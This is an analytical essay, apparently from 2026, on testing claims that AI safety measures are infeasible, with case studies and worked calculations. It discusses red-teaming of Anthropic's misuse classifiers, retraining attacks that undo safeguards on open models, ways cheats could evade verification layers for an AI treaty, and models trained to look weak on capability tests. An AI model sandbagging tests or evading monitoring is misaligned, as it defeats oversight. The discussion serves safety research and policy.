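The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built a very large weapons program, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Inspectors might not have discovered the program quickly, since United Nations inspectors in Iraq, who had unusually strong powers, needed about four years to get the government to admit it had produced biological weapons.

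From 1995, negotiators worked on a protocol that would have required countries to declare certain laboratories and accept visits to them. The negotiations collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that the visits would not catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk.

The skeptics had a strong technical case. The same equipment can make vaccines or weapons, and a weapons program can fit in an ordinary building, where its operators can destroy the stocks before inspectors arrive. Still, no country has operated under the protocol, so we don't know how much cheating it would have detected or deterred. A ban without verification failed to stop a determined government, and governments could not agree on a remedy, but this doesn't show that every remedy would have failed.

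### Technologies that nobody built

The previous cases are about meeting a rule, but some researchers have looked for technologies that societies could have developed and didn't. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argues that people who fear a dangerous machine should at least consider preventing anyone from building it. She observes that AI safety researchers are eager to make enormous efforts to solve enormous technical problems, but tend to treat the difficulty of slowing AI as a reason not to try. Her research group, AI Impacts, has collected cases of people holding back from technologies despite strong incentives to pursue them, including geoengineering, which would deliberately alter the climate, and trials that infect volunteers to test vaccines.

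These cases show that norms and regulators can hold back something valuable for a long time without a global treaty. But a geoengineering company would have few paying customers, and a vaccine trial needs doctors and official approval. AI companies already have customers and can train models without a license.

*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, lists many technologies that governments abandoned or never built. Governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they started or considered. The United States gave up nuclear-powered aircraft, and nobody built the 10-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller planned. Maas argues that people underestimate restraint because they forget the weapons that countries didn't build. They may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked.

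Maas is right that this bias exists, but a collection of abandoned projects can create the opposite bias. A canceled project is evidence of restraint only if it would probably have worked and somebody still wanted it. Maas says, for instance, that electric cars lost to gasoline cars in the early 1900s because buyers saw gasoline cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring. Poor batteries are at least as good an explanation, especially given what happened in California in the 1990s. He acknowledges that cost, infighting and doubts about the technology explain some of his cases, and that only a few reflect real concern about risk or treaty commitments. He has compiled about 160 candidate cases but says many need much more analysis.

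Writers choose the cases they know, and the best-known cases are dramatic successes or failures, so the share of successes in this history is a poor estimate of the odds of success for AI safety rules. A researcher who wanted a starting estimate would need to list proposals before looking at how they turned out, and include the ones that governments rejected as infeasible.

### Why AI may be harder

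Many AI safeguards resemble the catalytic converter because a company can add them to its product and keep selling it. A filter on a model, for example, may turn out to be cheaper than the company feared. A pause, by contrast, restricts the product itself. The 1963 test ban treaty succeeded partly because it let the nuclear powers keep testing underground, and the American military made a large underground program a condition of its support. An AI agreement might also be easier to reach if it left developers another way to make progress, but it would then slow them down less.

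Maas lists conditions that helped countries abandon earlier technologies on their own, including a long development path with no profitable products along the way, control by a single institution, and public aversion. AI companies, however, earn money from each new model, and several are competing to build the next. Public aversion to AI has probably grown since he wrote in 2022.

The speed of AI progress is a more serious difference. The carmakers took 11 years to meet a weakened version of the 1970 limits, and seismologists needed most of a decade to reach the standard the United States wanted. Even at the slowest rate of algorithmic progress that Barnett cites, the number of chips needed for the same result falls by a factor of three each year. A monitoring system designed to find groups of 100,000 chips would therefore have to find groups of about 15 after eight years (100,000 / 3⁸).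 Researchers would need to finish the system much sooner, or governments would need to limit algorithmic research too.

Finally, a nuclear explosion sends waves through the Earth even if the country responsible wants to hide it, and a training run has no equivalent signal. The largest data centers are hard to hide because they need a lot of power and many specialized chips, and current proposals for verifying AI agreements rely heavily on this. But an inspector would still have to determine what the chips were doing, much as a laboratory inspector has to tell vaccine production from weapons work. If developers learn to train dangerous models on a few chips, the biological weapons treaty will be a closer comparison than the test ban.

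## Technical trials of measures said to be unworkable

Anthropic has published what its filters cost to run, so we can check whether they became cheaper with practice, as catalytic converters did. There is less evidence for other AI safety measures, some of which exist only as laboratory experiments or proposals.

### What misuse classifiers cost

To meet its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic built classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs. People who call such filters unworkable usually mean that they cost too much to run and refuse too many harmless requests. The first prototype had both problems, according to Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). In a paper also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found that an improved version added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38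 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that these drawbacks made the system less practical. In its successor, a check that needs very little computation screens all traffic and passes only about 5.5% of it to a more computationally demanding classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computation at roughly 1%. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on December 1, 2025, the new system flagged 0.05% of requests. On a service with 10 million requests a day, that would be 5,000 refusals a day, compared with 38,000 extra refusals at the earlier rate.

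Anthropic says the new system cut refusals by 87%, but the two refusal rates behind that figure were measured in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues found that classifiers of the older design refused 0.073% of requests in production traffic, and the new system refuses about a third fewer than that. The reduction in computation is much clearer, since the new system needs only 3.5% as much as the older one.

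The benefits are substantial too. The first generation cut the success rate of attacks in Anthropic's tests from 86% to 4.4%. Testers then spent about 1,700 hours on the new system, made 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness. They had found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 weaknesses on average, and the chance of finding one or none would be

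e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 12%.

The new system is therefore probably stronger, but a single test of this size doesn't settle it.

These figures all come from Anthropic's own staff and cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Experts working outside the company's bounty program also broke an intermediate version, with substantial effort. No filter stops everyone, but the claim that a good one is too expensive for developers is no longer credible for this kind of misuse.

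### Safeguards in models that anyone can download

Classifiers work only while the developer runs the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them and retrain it to undo its refusals. Earlier attempts to make models resist retraining failed within several hundred training steps, so people had good reason to think open models could not be safeguarded.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to prevent models from learning the dangerous knowledge during training. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one on unfiltered text. For others, they removed documents containing two or more terms from a list related to biological threats, which took out 8% to 9% of all documents. In a less strict version,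 a small program checked the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

The filtered models contained much less knowledge of the sensitive topics and performed as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tasks. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times what the best earlier safeguards withstood. But 300 million tokens is about 1/1,800 of the models' original training text, so an attacker with more text and money might still succeed.

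O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model can use dangerous information if somebody supplies it, for example through a search tool. Another safeguard helped, but no defense they tested stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it outside documents.

It is also unclear whether the results apply to frontier models. The researchers measured knowledge mainly with a public multiple-choice test of harmless facts related to biological weapons, and they stopped training their models once the unfiltered one could answer about half the questions. A much more capable model might work out some of what the filter removed. Filtering would also be a poor defense against hacking, because a model needs much the same knowledge to write software as to attack it. If a developer releases a model and the filter turns out to be inadequate, the developer can't recall the copies.

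The claim that nothing can protect an open model is too strong, at least when attackers have modest resources. No experiment has yet shown that filtering would protect a frontier model from a well-funded group.

### Protecting the weights from theft

A developer that keeps its model weights private has to stop people from stealing them. In 2024, the research institute RAND proposed five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each defined by the attackers it should stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 professional hackers who make only a moderate effort, and SL3 criminal gangs and malicious insiders. SL4 should stop the standard operations of leading state hackers, and SL5 their top-priority operations.

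In announcing version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic quoted RAND's judgment that SL5 is "currently not possible" and "will likely require assistance from the national security community." The word "currently" means that this could change. The second remark suggests that a company may be unable to achieve SL5 alone but able to do so with a government's help. Shortening this to "nobody can protect model weights" would greatly broaden RAND's claim.

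There appears to be no public evidence that any developer has since reached SL5. Anthropic's security work in late 2026, which included fixing 18,000 issues, should make its systems harder to break into. But the number of flaws fixed doesn't show how many remain or which attackers could exploit them.

A developer would find it hard to prove that its model is secure against theft. A government could ask its own intelligence agency to try to steal the model. If the agency succeeded, the developer would know that its defenses were inadequate, but if it failed, a rival state with more time or better methods might still get in. A company that has noticed no theft may also have missed one, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

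### Where the chips are

Stolen weights are useful only to someone with the chips to run them, and many proposals for controlling AI depend on knowing where chips are. A location check uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends a chip a random challenge, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal can have traveled at most 2,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of the server. Using several servers can narrow down the location further.

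Delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. The method is therefore good at confirming that a chip is in roughly the right region, but bad at finding a missing one. It also fails if somebody copies the secret key to another device, and it doesn't show what the chip is computing.

In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require such checks on advanced chips that American companies export. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia that July over suspected tracking and remote shutdown features in its H20 chip. Days later, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips had no kill switches or back doors and should never have them, because hackers could exploit them.

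In December 2025, news emerged that Nvidia had built software that could estimate a chip's location partly from delays in its communication with the company's servers. Customers could choose whether to install it. The software is consistent with Reber's position, since he had objected to controls built into the hardware but accepted software that the owner chooses to use. But its existence makes it hard to argue that nobody can tell roughly where a chip is.

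It is much less clear whether the software would stop smuggling, and Nvidia's trials with willing customers can't settle the question. A smuggler has no reason to install an optional program. A compulsory check would need a penalty for chips that stop replying, and officials would have to tell smuggled chips from ones that had broken down or lost their connection.

### Checking an agreement

Inspectors would also have to know what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, considers how countries could check compliance with rules on activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors must confirm that a country has described its declared work accurately and look for work it hasn't declared. The paper proposes six layers of verification, based on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts.

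| Layer | How it would work | Readiness in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep logs of what they have run | Some versions are common, but determined states could probably get around them |
| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Technical problems unsolved |
| Sensors | Meters estimate total computation from power use, and trusted computers repeat part of the declared work | Technical problems unsolved |
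| Whistleblower programs | Staff can report violations safely | Ready to set up, with unclear effectiveness |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Precedents exist, with unclear effectiveness |
| National intelligence | Countries spy on each other | Already in use, but hard for third parties to check |

Baker and colleagues found a plausible way to deal with every problem they identified. This is encouraging, but engineers often discover new problems once they start building. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of the technologies still need to be built or tested under attack. They expect that cheaters could get around the first three layers until there is much more research.

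They also describe the layers as largely independent. If each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, a cheat would have about a 1.6% chance (0.5⁶) of escaping all six. But inspectors can't attach a network tap or a power meter to a data center they haven't found. A cheat at a hidden site would therefore face at most four layers, and would have about a 6% chance (0.5⁴) of escaping four. The chance would be higher still if the same loyal staff withheld information from both whistleblower programs and interviewers.

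*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China and includes a draft treaty. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000, outside monitored facilities.

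These limits are very strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone could already download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The draft would let people keep using such models but forbid training another on that scale.

A rough calculation shows how the limits fit together. An H100 working at half its top speed performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. They would take

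10²² / (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 625,000 seconds,

or about a week, to reach the monitoring threshold, and about two years to reach the ban. A small unmonitored group could therefore break the rule on approval fairly easily but would struggle to carry out a forbidden run.

Better algorithms would weaken this protection, because a permitted run would achieve more each year. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research that would lead toward superintelligence or make cheating harder to detect. Inspectors would enforce this ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers. This ban is probably the hardest part of the plan to verify, because a researcher can develop an idea without using many chips.

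Scher and colleagues believe their plan would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it when it was written. Governments can already do some of what it requires, such as tracking chip shipments, collecting intelligence and sending people to data centers. The plan also calls for tamper-resistant controls on the chips themselves, which engineers still have to develop. Until they do, inspectors would need continuing physical access. Nobody has tried to run all these parts together.

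### A limit based on prediction

Counting operations measures what goes into a model rather than how capable it becomes. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that is closer to capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants developers to compare models by how well they predict text. If pᵢ is the probability a model gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

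perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity. The test text is a fixed sample of company code held out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The third column below shows the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token for each score, assuming natural logarithms.

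| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI says emerged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Models still to come | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

Pachocki expects more surprising abilities in the last range and warns that OpenAI may not be testing for them, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. He wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they won't cross until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Finding a better way to monitor models than reading their written reasoning might meet that condition. Further limits would follow. A limit of this kind would last until the safety work was done, unlike Anthropic's wait,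 which ends after 14 days regardless of what anyone has learned.

The proposal still lacks detail. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that he also did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

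Pachocki concedes four weaknesses in the measure, which Mint's *Explained* lists.

Prediction scores are hard to compare across developers, who use different test texts and training data and divide text into tokens differently. Microsoft managed a comparison with OpenAI, but it had OpenAI's permission to use its test text and already used the same tokens. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, reported that the company's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on that text, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. For other companies, he suggests measuring predictions per byte, which doesn't depend on how a company divides text into tokens.

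Perplexity also doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and a better score doesn't always mean a more accurate model. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) analyzes mathematically why this happens. A model that answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly but is always 99.9% confident has a perplexity of about 2.0, because perplexity heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A model that answers 80% correctly and is always 80% confident gets a better, lower score of about 1.65.

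A more serious weakness is that perplexity doesn't capture capabilities gained after pretraining. Teaching a model to reason step by step can make it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop just below GPT-4's score, the limit might have allowed nearly all the progress OpenAI made in that time. A limit would therefore have to rely heavily on Pachocki's "other measurements".

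Finally, nobody knows the lowest possible score. Some text is unpredictable, so no model can reach a log-perplexity of zero. As models approach the floor, Pachocki expects smaller improvements in the score to bring larger leaps in ability. Developers would then find it hard to space their limits sensibly, and small measurement errors would matter more.

A binding limit would also give companies close to it a reason to make their models look worse on a test, whereas companies usually want their models to look as good as possible. A company could train its model on less code, for example, so that it scored badly on OpenAI's test while getting better at everything else. An outside evaluator would need secret test texts on many subjects and some assurance that the model under test was the company's best.

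A cap on the total computing power a company uses for AI research would avoid some of these problems. It would apply however many training runs the company divided its experiments into. If only single runs were limited, a company could carry out 1,000 experiments of 10²¹ operations each, 10²⁴ in all, without any of them reaching the monitoring threshold in the draft treaty. A cap would also restrict the smaller-scale research that can offset most of a delay like Anthropic's.

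Inspectors could check such a cap partly by counting chips and measuring electricity use, without running the company's models. They would still have to separate research from serving customers, and a company might label experiments as customer work. The cap would also have to fall as algorithms improved. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz thinks perplexity is a much better guide than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

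Each measure could partly make up for the other's gaps. A perplexity limit would catch a company that used better algorithms to train a stronger base model with the same chips. A research cap would slow the work on reasoning that perplexity does not capture. Nobody has tested the combination, and OpenAI's and Microsoft's scores are so far only a trial of the measurement.

### Willing hosts and determined cheats

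Baker and colleagues want companies to volunteer for pilot programs. A pilot at one data center could test whether a network tap can confirm a declared training run without revealing the model. It could also measure how much the tap slows the work, what it costs per chip and how often it raises false alarms. If inspectors checked 1,000 data centers a month and wrongly flagged 1% of them, they would have to investigate ten compliant sites each time. Unexplained earthquakes caused the same kind of trouble for the test-ban negotiators.

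However, a company that volunteers has no reason to cheat. A red team hired to defeat the system is a better test, but it can't spend what a government could on a secret data center or on bribing staff. The results also depend on who attacks. Testers in Anthropic's bounty program never fully broke its intermediate classifier, but experts outside the program did. A pilot that survives its first red team should therefore face stronger ones, and the organizers should publish how much time and money each team had.

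A pilot cannot make governments or companies consent to a measure. A government might accept that inspections work and still refuse them because it fears for its military secrets or expects to win the AI race. A developer might agree that a perplexity limit is measurable but object to where its rivals want to set it. A pilot could ease the fear about secrets if it showed that inspectors learned only what they were supposed to, but better measurement would not persuade a government that refuses because it wants to win the race.

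## How to test a claim that a safety measure is infeasible

A pilot is only one step in testing a claim of infeasibility. Somebody first has to work out what the claim means and what the pilot should measure. A full test would go roughly in this order:

1. State who would act, what they would do, by when, at what cost, and what would count as success.
2. Identify which kind of infeasibility the claim is about.
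3. Make a starting estimate from comparable cases.
4. Ask forecasters how likely success is if the named actors make a serious attempt.
5. Run the smallest trial that could change the decision.
6. Have people with no stake in the answer judge the result.
7. Fix in advance which results would change each side's mind.

The two sides should settle the last two points before the trial starts. Afterwards, each side will know which judges and standards favor it.

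### Making the claim testable

"Nobody could verify a pause" is too vague to test. A better version might be that by the end of 2028, American and Chinese inspectors with $1 billion a year could not achieve a 90% chance of finding a secret training run on 10,000 chips within three months. Someone who thinks they could do it for $2 billion a year disagrees with the skeptic only about the price.

One can find out which kind of infeasibility people have in mind by asking whether they would support the measure if the obstacle disappeared. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favor an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, and presumes that Amodei would still oppose it. If so, no evidence about China's willingness to comply would change Amodei's mind, and the argument should be about whether a pause is desirable.

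### Starting from comparable cases

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies why large projects run over budget, developed reference-class forecasting. It builds on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that planners focus on the details of their own project and neglect how similar ones turned out. The forecaster collects comparable past projects, works out the spread of their results, and places the new project within that spread. In 2004, reviewers of a proposed tram line in Edinburgh started from a base cost of £255 million. Judging by past rail projects, the budget needed to be 40% higher (£357 million) for an even chance of covering the final cost, and 57% higher (about £400 million) for an 80% chance.

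The forecaster should compare a safety measure only with cases where people made a serious attempt. Including proposals that nobody tried would confuse how often people try with how often they succeed. The forecaster should also choose the cases before looking at how they ended.

Small groups of cases need care. If three serious attempts at something have all failed, the success rate so far is zero, but it would be rash to forecast zero for the fourth. One old rule, due to the mathematician Laplace, estimates the chance of success after k successes in n attempts as

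(k + 1) / (n + 2),

which gives 1/5, or 20%, for the fourth attempt. The rule assumes that every success rate was equally likely before anyone saw the cases.

Choosing the comparison group is harder. Inspections of AI data centers might belong with the monitoring of nuclear tests or with the inspection of biological laboratories. If the estimate is 60% from one group and 20% from the other, the forecaster should report both and explain the difference between the groups, which here is mainly how easily a country can hide a violation.

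### Forecasts that depend on an attempt

The next step is to ask forecasters how likely the measure is to succeed if someone seriously attempts it, which can be high even if an attempt is unlikely. A well-known weakness of such conditional forecasts is that nobody can score them if the attempt never happens. Forecasters then have little reason to think carefully, and a group with a strong opinion can state it without fear of being proved wrong.

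There is also a subtler problem. Governments are more likely to try a measure in circumstances where it would work anyway. Suppose relations between two countries are equally likely to turn out friendly or hostile:

| | Chance that they attempt an agreement | Chance that it succeeds if they do |
|---|---|---|
| **Friendly** | 40% | 70% |
| **Hostile** | 5% | 10% |

Most attempts will happen in the friendly case, so a forecaster who is asked how likely an agreement is to succeed if the countries attempt one should answer

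(0.5 × 0.40 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 63%.

But if a campaign persuaded the two governments to try regardless of their relations, the chance of success would be the average of 70% and 10%, or 40%. An official deciding whether to push for an attempt needs the 40% figure. Forecasters should therefore know what would prompt the attempt, and ideally give separate estimates for friendly and hostile relations.

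Both problems are less serious if the condition is something small that a funder controls. A funder with ten proposed pilots could collect forecasts for all of them and then randomly choose two to run. Every forecast would have a 20% chance of being scored, and the choice would not depend on how promising each pilot looked. A good record on pilots would also be some reason to trust a forecaster on larger questions, such as those about treaties, which nobody can choose at random.

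### The smallest useful trial

A trial is worth running only if some possible result would change what people do next. If officials would reject inspections even after a perfect demonstration, a demonstration meant to change their decision would waste money. If they would approve a larger trial after a good result, the first trial can be small.

In a good example of a staged design, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests making developers use a minimum share of their computing power for safety research. Regulators would find it hard to tell such research from work that makes models more capable, so companies would have to publish the results and most of the code. A company that used this computing power to improve its models would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors. The minimum would start at perhaps 5%, low enough to do little harm even if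 companies used all of it to improve capabilities. Regulators would raise it to about 25% only if it seemed to be producing safety work.

Each stage should test for the problem that is most likely to make the measure fail and is easy to check. In this example, that means testing whether published research is still useful for safety after companies leave out what they want to keep secret.

### Practicing a pause

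Some people who want a pause propose a short one soon, partly as practice. They argue that governments can't stop an industry at a moment's notice, and that it would be foolish to try for the first time in an emergency. A short pause would create the procedures for a longer one. It might also show people who feel powerless over AI that their institutions can control it.

The main argument against practicing a pause is that a country ahead of its rivals would use up some of its limited lead. A pause that seems to have prevented nothing could also turn people against the next one. Opponents compare it to COVID-19 lockdowns, which governments imposed quickly but critics had years to organize against. The comparison is imperfect, because a lockdown disrupts nearly everyone's life and a halt in AI training would disrupt very few people's. Another worry is that an agency created to pause AI would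 never let it restart, as some people say happened with nuclear power.

Practicing a pause probably helps if it leaves something useful behind, such as trained auditors, a tested legal order and a way to confirm that work has stopped. AI Futures Project thinks the US government could order a pause today with very little preparation, for example by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. It also names two loopholes. Companies could generate training data beforehand, and their staff could keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. A drill with a fixed end date could test whether auditors notice either one. A second drill that went faster than the first would be direct evidence that practice helps, and polls before and after would show whether there was a backlash.

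OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are poor evidence on this question. Its September pause was much broader than its earlier ones, but it followed another accident, so its breadth may not have been due to practice.

### Choosing judges and committing in advance

Most people who know enough to judge whether a safety measure is feasible have a stake in the answer. Developers' employees own shares, and campaigners have reputations to protect. One solution is for each side to name a judge and for those two to choose a third, with all three paid the same whatever they decide. AI Futures Project suggests judging risk by giving several outside assessors employee-level access and taking a weighted average of their estimates, with the same weights for every company. It warns that companies would pressure these assessors. Judges are easier to protect from pressure if the two sides have already written down what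 counts as passing, because that leaves less to argue about.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, GovAI researcher Zilan Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead over China would make them comfortable with pacing AI development. She reports that nobody seemed to have a clear answer, and the implicit one was "the larger, the better." Someone who holds this view can treat every lead as too small. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development.

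Supporters of a measure should also have to name a number. Before the first serious trial of a network tap, for example, they should say whether they would drop it if it missed half of the cheating, or argue that the next version will work. Either answer may be reasonable.

### Two ways to be wrong

People can abandon a measure that would have worked, or they can spend years on one that can't work. Let p be the probability that the measure works. Let B be the loss from abandoning a workable measure and C the loss from pursuing an unworkable one. Pursuing it is the better bet if

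pB > (1 − p)C, which means p > C / (B + C).

Suppose B is 90. A pilot that would waste 10 if the measure failed is worth running if p is above 10 / 100, or 10%. If a long unilateral halt failed, the loss would be 210 because a careless rival would have taken the lead, so the halt is worth trying if p is above 210 / 300, or 70%.

These thresholds also determine how much evidence people need. Suppose comparable cases suggest a 20% chance that a measure is workable, or odds of 1 to 4. That is enough for the pilot, but the halt needs a 70% chance, or odds of 7 to 3, which are about nine times higher. If workable measures pass a certain trial 80% of the time and unworkable ones pass 20% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by four, which raises the chance only to 50%. Passing a second, independent trial of the same quality would raise it to 80%, which is enough for the halt.

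A measure can also pass its trial without reducing risk. For example, a company might file excellent reports and remain just as dangerous. In a hypothetical set of 100 proposed measures, 20 operate as designed and reduce risk, 30 operate as designed but make no difference to risk, and 50 don't operate at all. If the first two groups pass 80% of the time and the last group 20%, then 16, 24 and 10 will pass, respectively. Only 16 of the 50 that pass, or 32%, reduce risk. Pursuing a useless measure may also do harm beyond the wasted money, because people who think they are protected may take more risks.

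The remedy for gaming is to test what matters as directly as possible. AI Futures Project thinks that if a company trains its model to look weak on a capability test, auditors could probably detect this by retraining the model on AI research tasks to see whether hidden ability appears. Mowshowitz has a similar concern about risk reports, because he doesn't know how to specify one that a determined company couldn't game.

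The thresholds suggest who should bear the burden of proof. Doubters should have to explain why a step would be wasted if it takes few resources and can be reversed, while supporters should have to show that a step would probably work if it takes many resources and is hard to reverse. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, take a similar approach to slowing automated AI research. Unsure how serious the dangers are, they look for "low-regret" actions that would do little harm if the dangers turned out to be overblown.

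There are always more proposals than money, and doubters can't be expected to refute them all, so supporters of a pilot should still have to show that it is a better use of the funds than competing pilots. When one side holds the evidence, as a developer does on the cost of its own safeguards, it should have to produce that evidence or stop relying on it.

### Would China take the lead?

House Speaker Mike Johnson has said a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China in AI, according to Global Times' *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*. Others make the same claim about any slowdown. To test it, suppose the US government makes American developers halve the growth rate of frontier capability throughout 2027. The claim is right if the best Chinese model is better than the best American one at the end of that year, including unreleased models.

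"The lead" here means the lead in frontier models. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from Astral Codex Ten, argues that China is most likely to dominate in applications such as manufacturing and robotics, but that this would be a concern with or without a slowdown. Qian makes a similar distinction about electricity, noting that China generates about twice as much as the United States but that cheap power can't replace the advanced chips China lacks.

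The claim that a measure is useless or harmful if one country takes it alone depends on how far behind China is and how Chinese developers would respond. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14 months. However, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index suggests Chinese models have largely erased the American advantage in quality. Both findings can be true, because a small difference in test scores may still take months to close.

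A December 2026 analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are about 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work closely. They follow it partly by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. They can also buy training data and practice tasks more cheaply a few months after American companies have paid full price, and copy methods those companies have already proved.

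The larger figure comes mostly from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. It estimates that leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation closes about half of that gap. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* quotes Saif Khan as estimating that the gap could almost double without distillation. Khan has also written for the institute, so his estimate may not be independent support.

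### A year at half speed

The calculation is easiest if we measure progress in months at today's American speed. At half that speed, American developers make 6 months of progress in a year.

If China keeps its present pace, it makes 12. A lead of 6.5 months becomes

6.5 + 6 − 12 = 0.5 months.

With a starting lead of 6 to 7 months, the United States would end the year between level and one month ahead.

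Now suppose that China slows because it has less to follow. By ChinaTalk's figures, following American work removes about half of the gap that would otherwise exist. Assume that it always does. Without any following, the gap would shrink during the year from 13.5 months to 13.5 + 6 − 12 = 7.5. Following removes half of that, so the actual lead is

7.5 / 2 ≈ 3.8 months.

In this case, China progresses at three quarters of its former speed and makes 9 months of progress. The United States loses a large part of its lead but keeps the rest, which is consistent with ChinaTalk's conclusion about restrictions on American developers.

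So a one-year slowdown would not give China the lead in either case. The United States would lose its lead about 13 months into the slowdown if China kept its pace, and about 27 months in if China slowed.

Several assumptions could change this result:

- **Unreleased models.** ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead because American companies hold their best models back for longer. This would leave 2.5 months in the first case instead of 0.5.
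- **How much China depends on following.** The half is an estimate of how far distillation has closed the gap, and using it to predict China's future speed is a further step. Developers who lost their model to copy might invest more in methods of their own.
- **What the law restricts.** Halving computing power costs less than halving speed. If 16 times the computing power is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth about 3. Giving up half would cost roughly 3 months of the lead that would exist without following, and it would cost them once, not every year.
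- **China's chips.** A US rule that took effect on November 19 restricts the overseas data centers that Chinese companies rent. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that these supply about a third of the computing power China can use for frontier training. For every 10% of it that the rule really stops, China's frontier computing power would arrive a bit more than a month later by the end of 2028. But it is unclear whether the government will enforce the rule.

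The unit matters as well. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that people usually measure the gap by how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. In the second case, the lead shrinks from nearly 7 months of progress to 3.8. But American developers took twice as long to make that progress, so they passed China's level 7.5 months earlier. A headline could correctly report that China had fallen further behind in a year when it nearly halved the American lead, measured in months of progress.

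### Is that enough time?

ChinaTalk concludes that the United States does not necessarily need an agreement with China to regulate AI. The AI Futures Project disagrees, although it accepts that slower American progress would also slow China. Lifland wants China to join a slowdown lasting many years because he doubts that anyone will know within a year or two, with high confidence, how to make superintelligent AI safe.

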